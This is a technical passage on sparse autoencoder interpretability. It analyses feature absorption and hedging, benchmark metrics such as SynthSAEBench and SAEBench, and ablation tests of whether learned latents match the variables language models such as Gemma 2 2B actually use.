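The probes show that the activations contain enough information for nearly perfect detection, but the gap of 0.09 is not an exact measure of what the SAEs lost, because the probes and SAEs were scored differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each probe its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1, but counted an SAE latent as firing at any activation above zero. The probe average also includes all 4,096 features, while the SAE average is taken over latents and leaves out any feature that no latent matches. The published descriptions of the matching rule differ from one another, so anyone comparing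 a new SAE with the 0.88 should use the released code.

An F1 of 0.88 could result from severe absorption or from 4,096 latents that each make a few mistakes. In the four-child example, the average F1 was 0.867 even though the parent's latent missed four out of five inputs.

#### Recall and the number of active latents

Absorption lowers recall by causing missed firings, but recall also depends on L0. In the experiment, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Low recall is therefore not necessarily a better sign of absorption than low F1.

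This trade-off would occur even without absorption. By the earlier estimate, about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input are among the first 4,096, so an SAE that tracked exactly those features would need an L0 of about 25. At an L0 of 15, an SAE would have to miss some of them, and at an L0 of 45, it would have to fire latents whose features were absent. In Chanin's audit, the F1 of Matryoshka SAEs peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30, close to this estimate. For the other four designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15.

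#### Why matching pursuit reconstructs so well

A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the decoder column with the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has made k choices.

This procedure makes absorption easy. Suppose the columns are p and (p + c)/√2, as in the absorbed dictionary. The input p has dot products of 1 and 0.707 with them, so the procedure selects the first column. The input p + c has dot products of 1 and 1.414, so it selects the second. Neither choice leaves a remainder. An ordinary SAE needs the encoder row p − c to keep the parent's latent inactive on p + c, but here selecting the column with the largest dot product is enough.

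Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a different weakness by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the feature directions overlap. With more overlap, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less of the variance. They conclude that matching pursuit improves reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Since they kept the hierarchy the same, the experiment can't show how much absorption contributed to the low scores.

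### What the averages leave out

None of the metrics in the SynthSAEBench paper measures absorption directly, and neither its text nor its captions break the scores down by level of the tree. The missing breakdown matters because the most general features have little weight in the average. If each root had one latent, the 128 roots would account for 3.1% of the 4,096 latents, and an F1 of zero on all of them would lower the average by only 0.03.

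An appendix tests deeper trees, with two children per feature and up to six levels below the root. Matryoshka SAEs again led on MCC and F1, and matching pursuit again led on reconstruction. This is good evidence that the ranking of designs doesn't depend on one tree shape. The experiment has no version without a hierarchy, so it can't measure how much damage the hierarchy does. The new trees also contain 128 × 127 = 16,256 features, so if the total stayed at 16,384, the share of features in trees rose from 66% to 99% along with the depth.

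The recommended width of 4,096 latents causes a further problem. Chanin assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the first 4,096 features. The feature list goes through the trees level by level, so the cut-off falls partway through the third level below the roots and leaves the features above it in different situations.

| Features among the first 4,096 | Number | Their children |
|---|---|---|
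| Roots, first level and part of the second | 992 | All have latents |
| Rest of the second level | 1,696 | None has a latent |
| Part of the third level | 1,408 | They have no children |

Absorption can occur only when both the parent and the child have a latent, so it can affect the 992 parents in the first row. The 1,696 parents in the second row are at risk of feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in related features that have no latent of their own. The average score combines both groups.

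### Hedging with a single latent

The basic experiment in *Feature Hedging* uses the running example's data, in which the child is present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, but the SAE has only one latent.

That latent learned a mixture of the parent and the child, whereas a human reader would want it to represent only the parent. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

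Reconstruction error alone explains the result. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ. In the basis (p, c), that matrix has 0.25 and 0.05 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it, so its leading eigenvector is proportional to p + 0.236c. This prediction is close to the measured ratio of a quarter.

| Latent's direction | Average squared error | Explained variance | Cosine with parent | F1 for parent |
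|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.050 | 0.787 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| p + 0.236c | 0.038 | 0.837 | 0.973 | 1.0 |

The mixed latent adds a little of the child when the parent fires alone, which creates a small error on 20% of inputs, but it reduces a large error on the 5% where both fire. It still fires exactly when the parent does, so its F1 is perfect. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in the experiment, because adding the child to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs.

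Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the child sometimes fired alone but was more likely to fire with the parent, the latent mixed in some of the child under a weak penalty (0.001) but not under a strong one (0.1). When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the child. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly.

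For the 1,696 second-level parents in the benchmark, the mixture would include four children. Suppose exactly one child fires whenever the parent does, with the parent's strength, and each child is equally likely to be the one. The best single direction is then p plus a quarter of each child, which has a cosine of 0.894 with p. A child's column that has absorbed half of its parent also has a cosine of 0.894 with its planted direction, so either defect would lower MCC by the same amount.

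### Signs that separate hedging from absorption

The full set of weights is usually enough to distinguish the two, but the cosine with a planted direction is not. *Feature Hedging* compares the two on several points.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Parent and child both have one | One of the features has none |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Gains a negative amount of the child | Gains some of the child (positive in a hierarchy) |
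| Decoder of the parent's latent | Stays on the parent | Changes in the same way as the encoder |
| Wider SAE | Makes it worse | Makes it better |
| Required relation | Hierarchy | Any correlation |

The decoder of the parent's latent is the most useful sign for telling absorption from hedging. If a new latent for the child absorbs the parent, the parent latent's encoder changes but its decoder does not. If the parent latent had been hedging, its decoder should lose some of the child's direction once the child has its own latent.

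To measure hedging in language models, the experimenters trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. They then compared the old latents' decoder columns in the two SAEs, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

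On Gemma 2 2B, across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 and below, but it persisted even at the largest width. In one example from a separate test, which added a single latent, the new latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

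Widening an SAE worsens absorption but reduces hedging, and narrowing it does the reverse. The benchmark's standard width of 4,096 creates the conditions for both problems.

### How Matryoshka training discourages absorption

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025. These SAEs put their latents in a fixed order and sum the reconstruction losses from several nested groups. On SynthSAEBench, the groups contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Each group has to reconstruct the whole input without using later latents, so the early ones tend to represent common, general features.

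Suppose the inner group contains only the parent's latent and the outer group contains both latents. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the inner group returns nothing for p + c. The outer group still reconstructs p + c, but the inner group's error also counts, which discourages absorption.

| Parent's latent | Inner group's average squared error |
|---|---|
| Absorbed: direction p, silent on p + c | 0.100 |
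| Planted: direction p, fires on p + c | 0.050 |
| Hedged: direction p + 0.236c, fires on p + c | 0.038 |

Keeping the parent's latent active halves the inner group's error. The last row is the basis of the objection in *Feature Hedging*, which is that the inner group hedges because it is a narrow SAE.

The outer group limits the hedging because a tilted parent latent cannot reconstruct the input p exactly. But a small tilt reduces the inner error in proportion to its size and increases the outer error only in proportion to its square, so some tilt always lowers the total error. With equal weight on the two groups and no sparsity penalty, the best latent in this example contains about an eighth as much of the child as of the parent.

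The researchers proposed adjusting the weight on the inner groups until absorption and hedging cancel, since absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents, while a weight of zero led to absorption and much higher weights led to hedging. They caution that a single weight can't always balance every family of features.

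They also tested this on Gemma 2 2B, giving each group a fixed multiple of the next larger group's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and its absorption score remained good. TPP measures whether removing a few latents damages a classifier for one concept more than classifiers for related concepts. Chanin's later audit advises against using TPP, which weakens the support for this result.

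Matryoshka leads on SynthSAEBench, as expected if its design reduces absorption. But the benchmark may also suit it unusually well, because Matryoshka's smallest group has 128 latents, exactly the number of roots. The deeper trees in the appendix also have 128 roots. A version with 50 or 500 roots would show whether the advantage depends on this match.

### The audit's perfect SAE

In May 2026, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test whether common SAE benchmarks reward recovering planted features. He trained 35 SAEs of the same five designs at seven L0 levels, and recreated three of the benchmarks using planted features as the concepts. He also included his hand-built oracle dictionary, which represents the first 4,096 features perfectly, in the comparison.

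Spurious correlation removal (SCR) failed this test. The benchmark trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender, so that the classifier can rely on either. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the default setting of ten removed latents, SCR ranked the oracle, whose latents are the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

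The audit also compared how each benchmark and MCC ranked the trained SAEs. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that they agreed completely.

| Benchmark | Setting | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 latents removed | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents removed | +0.60 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | +0.70 |
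| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | +0.49 |

Sparse probing did better, but at its default of 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs had accuracies above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Absorption could be present without lowering these accuracies, because 16 latents are more than enough to reconstruct a parent that four children have absorbed. A dictionary with that defect would have an MCC of 0.766, within the measured range, but hedging could produce the same value.

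Chanin left SAEBench's absorption metric out of the audit because the metric diagnoses a specific failure and doesn't measure general quality. That is a reasonable limit for a study of quality scores, but it means the audit never tested the metric against planted hierarchies, even though the data to do so already existed.

### Poor recovery without any hierarchy

The synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* rules out absorption and hedging as general explanations for poor recovery, because its features fire independently and the SAEs have a latent for each one.

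When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only three of them. When firing rates varied widely, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly those that fired most often.

The experimenters suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input, which gives training fewer alternative solutions to find. Overlap between features probably made the task harder for all four. With so many random directions in only 100 dimensions, each feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages roughly 0.37, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The recovery rates therefore don't carry over to the larger benchmark.

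The same study tested whether scores on language models could reveal this kind of failure. It compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with random starting directions. For BatchTopK, the restricted version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the ordinary one scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts by changing latents, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. The gap was larger for one-latent probes, where they scored 0.66 and 0.72.

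They argue that such columns have essentially no chance of matching the model's real features, so the scores don't prove that an SAE has found those features. But the restriction is looser than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. The restricted SAEs could therefore have learned a good deal about the features, so their high scores are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than the oracle's low rank on SCR.

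## Test which decomposition matches the variables in use

A dictionary is faithful if its latents correspond to the variables that later layers of the model use. The activations at one layer can't establish this, because the planted and absorbed dictionaries both reproduce them exactly. A tester also has to know how later layers use those activations. SynthSAEBench has no equivalent of these layers, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score only reconstruction, recovery, classification and sparsity. The tester can plant a readout to fill this role, a function that maps the activation vector to a number, as a later layer might.

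Some researchers use "faithful" in a weaker sense. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) feeds an SAE's reconstruction into the model's remaining layers to obtain its predictions. The loss-recovered score that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench* works the same way. Both dictionaries would pass such a test, because any exact reconstruction does.

### A readout that uses the parent

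Suppose the readout in the running example is p·x, which returns 1 whenever the parent is present. To find out which latents the readout depends on, the tester uses ablation, which means encoding an input, setting one latent to zero, decoding the result and applying the readout again. If the SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, the tester adds the original reconstruction error back after decoding, so that only the chosen latent's contribution changes.

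The next table shows what happens on the input p + c. Its last column is for a second readout, introduced below.

| Latent switched off | What remains | Parent readout | Joint readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p + c | 1 | 1 |
| Planted, parent's latent | c | 0 | 0 |
| Planted, child's latent | p | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed, parent's latent | p + c | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed, child's latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parent's latent controls the parent readout on every input in the planted dictionary, but only when the parent fires without the child in the absorbed one. In the absorbed dictionary, the latent is already inactive on the 20% of parent inputs that contain the child, so switching it off doesn't change the readout on those inputs. For example, switching off the "starts with S" latent would not remove that feature from "short".

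Switching off the absorbed dictionary's child latent removes both the parent and the child from p + c. No setting of the two latents removes only the parent, because that would leave c, and the columns p and p + c can produce c only if one of the activations is negative.

Ablation also detects partial absorption. If the child's column contains δ of the parent, switching off the parent's latent on p + c lowers the readout from 1 to δ. In Chanin and colleagues' partially absorbed toy SAE, where δ was about 0.78, the readout would fall by only 0.22.

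### A readout that uses both features as one unit

The joint readout, max(0, (p + c)·x − 1), returns 1 on p + c and 0 on the other two inputs, p and 0. Its output depends on the total activation along p + c, regardless of how that total is split between the two features.

With this readout, the absorbed dictionary is the faithful one, because its child latent switches the readout on and off and its parent latent has no effect on it. In the planted dictionary, switching off either latent reduces the readout to zero, so neither latent alone corresponds to the variable in use.

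One could also describe the joint readout as a check for "parent and child", which would make both planted latents valid inputs. This description predicts the ablation results too, but it requires two latents and a rule for combining them, while the absorbed dictionary requires only one latent. Faithfulness is therefore partly a matter of degree for this readout.

### Outputs on ordinary inputs are not enough

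A tester cannot identify the readout by recording its output on every input in the data. The following table adds two more readouts to show why.

| Readout | Formula | 0 | p | p + c | c (never occurs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | p·x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either unit | max(0, (p − c)·x) + max(0, c·x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | c·x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint | max(0, (p + c)·x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

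The either-unit readout adds the outputs of two detectors, one for the parent alone and one for the parent with its child. These detectors correspond one-to-one with the absorbed dictionary's latents. On the data, the either-unit readout always gives the same output as the parent readout, and the child readout always gives the same output as the joint readout. The readouts in each pair differ only on c, which the hierarchy rules out.

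The tester therefore has to create an input that never occurs naturally. Ablating the absorbed dictionary's latents can't do this, because it turns natural inputs only into 0, p or p + c, on which the paired readouts agree. Ablating the planted dictionary's parent latent turns p + c into c, on which the readouts differ. An SAE that has absorbed the parent is thus unsuitable for testing whether the parent is a separate variable, unless the tester also removes p directly.

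Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that statistics of activations and outputs don't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Their proof adds a linear term to the readout that is zero on all the observed data but not along the direction of the edit. In the running example, the data span the whole plane of p and c, so no such term exists for edits within that plane. If the tester knew that the readout was linear, its outputs on 0, p and p + c would determine its output on c, so the ambiguity in the table comes from the thresholds. When the parent never fires alone, even a linear readout can be ambiguous, because p isn't in the span of inputs such as p + c₁ and p + c₂.

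The gradient of the readout provides some of the missing information. At p + c, the gradient of the joint readout is p + c and the gradient of the child readout is c, so the tester can distinguish them without creating an unnatural input. The gradient can be inaccurate for large edits. It predicts that ablating the absorbed child latent would lower the joint readout by 2, but the readout falls by only 1 and stops at zero.

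Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients predict the effects of ablating single latents in four pairs of language models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear probe. A latent's correlation with a behaviour therefore does not reliably predict what ablating it will do.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2

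Chanin and colleagues ran ablations on Gemma 2 2B to find out how it identifies the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They examined the activation at the new word's token using the SAEs Google released for the model. For each letter, they trained a probe to recognise it from the activation, which gave an estimate of the letter's direction.

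In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main "starts with S" latent (6510, F1 0.81) didn't fire on "short", although the probe recognised the S and the model could spell the word. The "short" latent (1085) fired instead. It fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does, which was enough to make up for the missing latent even though its cosine with the probe direction was only 0.12.

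To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latents one at a time. They measured the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

The ablation alone doesn't show which part of latent 1085's column mattered, so Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the column and ablated what was left. This time the ablation had no significant effect.

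In the running example, the second ablation corresponds to removing c from p + c, which leaves p. The parent readout would stay at 1 and the joint readout would fall to 0. The result is thus good evidence that the model doesn't use "short" and "starts with S" as one inseparable unit when it names the first letter. It also shows that latent 6510 is an unreliable monitor, because on "short" the letter information that the model uses comes through another latent.

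The experiments don't rule out the either-unit readout, which would also stay at 1 if only p remained. The reverse edit could rule it out by removing the probe direction from the activation on "short" and leaving the rest of latent 1085's contribution in place. Chanin and colleagues don't describe this edit. The two ablations they did run would imply its result if later layers were linear, but those layers aren't linear.

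The evidence also covers only one task. The model might use all of latent 1085 as a unit when it processes the meaning of "short", and the absorbed latent would then be faithful for that purpose. A dictionary's faithfulness can differ between readouts of the same layer.

In a further experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named. They switched off the latent for the true letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this changed the answer substantially on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing. However, they don't report whether the words with unchanged answers were the ones with an absorbed first letter.

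### The absorption rate

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the analysis into a procedure:

1. Train a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and keep the rest for testing.
2. Choose the main latents for the letter with the test for feature splitting, which adds a latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
3. Find the test tokens that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
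4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens. (They use integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the activation moves from zero to its actual value.)
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent whose ablation hurts the correct letter most has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly as starting with the letter.

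Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that F1 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 and ablation margins from 0.5 to 3.0 work well. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is very loose. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, and roughly one random latent in nine would exceed the threshold. They use the cosine threshold mainly to avoid running ablations on obviously irrelevant latents, and the ablation margin does most of the filtering.

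The procedure omits the control that made the "short" example convincing, which removed the probe direction and ablated the rest. Under the joint readout, the absorbed dictionary is faithful, but its child latent has the largest effect on p + c and a cosine of 0.707 with the parent. If the tester had already fixed the parent's latent as the only main latent, step 5 would count this as absorption.

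In other respects the rate undercounts absorption. It misses partial absorption because the main latents must be completely inactive, so the toy SAE with a δ of 0.78 would score zero on inputs at full strength. The rate can also miss cases where two latents share the parent's direction, since neither may lead by the required margin.

The rate also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention copies the letter information from the word's own token to the position where the model answers. Ablating a latent at the word's token then has little effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the letter.

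Within these limits, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, but no clear pattern across layers. They also found it in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### From ablation to projection

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggest three ways to make the rate more flexible: measure how much of the probe direction each latent contributes instead of using ablation, count cases where several latents share the absorption, and count cases where the main latents still fire weakly. Karvonen and colleagues adopted all three changes in SAEBench. They had noticed that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, shared or both, so the original rate may severely underestimate absorption in those SAEs.

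Their version still trains a probe and selects the main latents using the F1 threshold of 0.03. It then compares contributions along the probe direction p. A latent with activation aⱼ and a decoder column dⱼ of length 1 contributes aⱼ(dⱼ·p). If the main latents together contribute less than the activation itself contains, the score for that token is

absorption fraction = A / (A + M)

Here A is the contribution of the absorbing latents and M is the contribution of the main latents. The score is zero if the main latents account for the whole projection. SAEBench averages the score over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and reports one minus the average so that higher is better.

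Suppose the parent's latent is the only main latent in the running example. The input p + c scores 1 under full absorption, because the child's latent supplies the whole parent, and δ under partial absorption. The average score over all the parent's inputs is 0.20 for full absorption and 0.10 for partial absorption with δ = 0.5. Unlike the original rate, this measure increases smoothly with absorption.

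Which latents can count as absorbing is less settled. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list allow every latent with a positive contribution, however small, so chance overlaps with the probe direction can add up across many latents. If 100 latents with random directions fired equally strongly in 2,304 dimensions, their positive contributions would total about 0.8 of the contribution of one perfectly aligned latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the benchmark's rule differently, with at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe direction. Chance overlaps would almost never reach that threshold.

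Karvonen and colleagues found that measured absorption falls as L0 rises. This is some evidence that chance overlaps don't dominate the published scores, because if they did, absorption should rise with L0 as more latents become active. Two absorption fractions are comparable only if they were computed with the same cosine threshold and the same limit on absorbing latents.

### Scores by architecture

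Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs. Their main results come from SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They plot absorption scores against L0 instead of giving one number per design, so the designs' ranking is easier to compare than their exact scores.

| Comparison | Result on absorption |
|---|---|
| Best design at usual L0 values | Matryoshka |
| Worst design | Standard ReLU with an L1 penalty |
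| p-annealing and Gated | p-annealing better, although Gated recovers more of the model's loss |
| Larger dictionary | Worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Higher L0 | Less absorption |

P-annealing changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training, and Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page says Matryoshka leads at an L0 of 20 to 200. Above that range, Karvonen and colleagues found that it often lost its advantage on their metrics. The ranking fits the view that Matryoshka training counteracts absorption. On Pythia-160M, however, the metrics that depend on labelled concepts, including absorption, behaved differently. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents spelling too weakly for a fair test.

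A good absorption score can also mean that the SAE has learned less. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEBench scores for SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one series, the score (one minus the absorption fraction) fell from 0.886 with a budget of 5 million to 0.782 with the full 500 million, so the SAE with the least training appeared to have the least absorption. Its L0 was also higher (352 compared with 268), which may explain part of the difference. In the running example, a dictionary with no latent for the child would have a perfect absorption score, because its parent latent would fire on every parent input.

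### Replace the probe with the planted direction

SAEBench's procedure gives misleading absorption scores on planted data if the tester only replaces the probe's estimate of the parent's direction with the known direction. In the running example, its test for splitting counts the child's latent as part of a harmless split. The procedure therefore adds that latent to the main latents, which then supply the whole parent, and the score is zero.

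| Dictionary | Original rate | SAEBench fraction | SAEBench fraction, parent's latent fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One child, δ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One child, full absorption | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Four children, full absorption | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

These values are calculations for the hand-built dictionaries, with p in place of the probe. The unmodified fraction goes from 0 to 0.10 and back to 0 as absorption increases. In the four-child case, it misses a failure on four out of five parent inputs. *Feature Hedging* lists two other SAEBench results that would expose the problem: the number of splits and the accuracy of a one-latent probe.

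A tester with planted data can avoid the problem by choosing the parent's latent in advance, for example the one whose decoder column is most similar to p. The tester can also count a latent as absorbing only if it fires with the parent's planted descendants, which excludes most chance overlaps. If feature directions overlap, the projection x·p includes contributions from unrelated features, so the parent's planted strength is a better measure of how much of the parent the input contains. The fraction is also worth reporting separately for each child, because an average over planted inputs gives more weight to common children, whereas SAEBench counts every token in the vocabulary once.

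With these changes, the fraction measures how far the SAE has absorbed the parent, but not which variable the readout uses. It is 0.20 for the absorbed dictionary whether the readout uses the parent or the joint unit. To decide whether 0.20 indicates a failure of faithfulness, the tester still needs the planted readout and the edits that distinguish the two cases.

### Trained networks with known variables

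A planted readout is artificial in that the tester chooses how it uses the features. A small trained network can be a more realistic test if the tester knows its variables and lets training determine how the network represents them.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 independent features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature had its own input and output, so Bal could check how an SAE latent affected the network's output. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten.

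In a TopK SAE with four active latents, each of the 22 features matched a decoder column with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. For two of the features, the absolute cosine was above 0.999, but the matching latent never fired in 500 tests with the feature present. The network had placed each of these two features in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE used one latent for each pair. That latent fired only for the other feature in the pair, but it counted as a match for both because absolute cosine ignores sign.

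Bal states in the abstract that up to 77% of the features recovered by a weaker SAE were inert in this way. That figure is misleading because it refers to 17 of the 22 best matches, and Bal mentions only one of the 17 as meeting the 0.90 threshold. In a rerun with fully deterministic training, the weaker SAE had 3 inert latents among 18 recovered features.

Ablating the inert latents had no effect, but forcing activation through them with the correct sign still changed the right output. The parent's latent in the absorbed dictionary behaves similarly on p + c. It is inactive there, so ablating it does nothing, but turning it on would still raise the parent readout by 1. Checking latents only by turning them on would therefore miss absorption.

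Bal's features fire independently, so the experiment doesn't test absorption. It would if a child feature fired only when its parent did, because the experimenter could then check whether the parent's latent still affected the parent's output when the child was present.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines recurrent networks trained on Sudoku and mazes. ("Hierarchical" refers to the networks' design, not to parent and child features.) Linear probes could read task variables from the networks' internal states, but the experimenters found that the networks didn't necessarily use those variables. Ablating SAE latents did more damage than removing the probe directions, but ablating the latents with the highest activations did no more damage than ablating randomly chosen ones. Without the random comparison, the damage could have looked like evidence that the SAE had isolated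 the important variables. Some latents may still have matched task variables, since the experimenters ranked latents by activation and not by their relation to a variable.

A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested latents for particular names in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Ablating one such latent reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average when that name was the answer. But the model answered 98% of the prompts correctly after fifteen latents were ablated, which suggests it had other routes to the answer. Similarly, on p + c, switching off either planted latent alone leaves the either-unit readout at 1, but switching off both reduces it to 0. A tester should therefore try latents in combination before concluding that a readout doesn't depend on them.

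## Score equivalent answers equally and report absorption separately

An intervention can show which dictionary matches a readout, but a recovery score still combines absorption with every other defect in the SAE. A tester can separate absorption from the other defects by measuring how much each metric penalises it, reversing it before scoring, or scoring a family of related latents together.

### Run both oracles first

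The planted oracle in Chanin's audit gives the score of a perfect SAE. Adding a second oracle, built from the absorbed dictionary, gives the score of an SAE whose only fault is absorption. In the running example, the two oracles score 1.0 and 0.854 on decoder MCC, so full absorption lowers the score by 0.146.

The absorbed oracle also works for larger trees. On each input, only the latent for the deepest active feature in a tree fires, and its decoder column combines that feature's direction with those of all its ancestors. If the strengths are equal and the directions are at right angles, a column that combines n directions has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. The next table gives values calculated from the published settings of SynthSAEBench-16k, with latents for the first 4,096 features.

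| Level of the tree | Latents | Directions in each column | Cosine with the latent's own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 128 | 1 | 1.000 |
| First | 512 | 2 | 0.707 |
| Second | 2,048 | 3 | 0.577 |
| Third | 1,408 | 4 | 0.500 |
| All (MCC) | 4,096 | | 0.580 |

The trained SAEs in the audit had MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. Absorption alone could produce almost any of these scores, but hedging also lowers MCC, so absorption may not be the cause. The absorbed oracle's average F1 would be about 0.80 if each latent counted as a detector for its own feature and parents fired with a child nine times in ten. The best trained SAE reached about 0.88.

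The gap between the oracles gives a scale for judging small differences. A loss of 0.05 in MCC is a third of the gap in the running example but an eighth of the gap in SynthSAEBench.

Both oracles should be scored with the benchmark's own code, since the matching rule can change the result. It helps to build the absorbed oracle twice, once with the parent slightly stronger than the child and once with it slightly weaker. If F1 jumps between the two, the score depends on how the code breaks ties.

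### Undo the absorption

Suppose the parent's latent has decoder column d₁ and activation z₁, and the child's latent has d₂ and z₂. For any number β,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + βz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − βd₁).

The right-hand side moves part of the child's column back to the parent's latent without changing the reconstruction. To remove the parent's direction p from the child's column, the tester sets β = (d₂·p)/(d₁·p), then rescales the column to length 1 and adjusts its activation to match. If the planted directions overlap, the dot products overstate how much of p each column contains, so the tester should fit each column as a combination of planted directions before computing β.

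In the running example, d₁ is p and d₂ is (p + c)/√2, so β is 0.707. On the input p + c, the child's latent fires at 1.414, and the parent's latent gets back 0.707 × 1.414 = 1.

| | Absorbed dictionary | After undoing the absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Child's decoder column | (p + c)/√2 | c |
| Parent's activation on p + c | 0 | 1 |
| Child's activation on p + c | 1.414 | 1 |
| Recall of the parent's latent | 0.8 | 1.0 |
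| L0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MCC | 0.854 | 1.0 |

This reverses the path from no absorption to full absorption in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, and it works from any point along that path.

The correction is most useful when an SAE has other faults too. Suppose the child's column points along p + c + 0.5e, where e is an unrelated direction at right angles to both. The SAE's MCC is 0.833. Removing p leaves c + 0.5e and raises MCC to 0.947. An ordinary benchmark would report only the total loss of 0.167, of which absorption caused 0.114 and the unrelated direction 0.053.

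The same arithmetic fits the "short" example in Gemma 2, where β, the ratio of the two latents' cosines with the probe, is about 0.2. The "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so the correction would restore the main latent to roughly its normal activation on "short". Applying the correction to every latent would require a minimum cosine to exclude chance overlaps with the probe.

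#### When the correction is too generous

Without limits, this procedure can repair almost any decomposition. For example, the columns (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2 span the same plane as p and c, so a tester free to choose any combination could turn them into the planted features and get an MCC of 1.0. The tester should therefore only subtract the parent from its children. The amount subtracted per unit of child should not exceed the lowest ratio of parent strength to child strength in the data, which is the limit for exact reconstruction.

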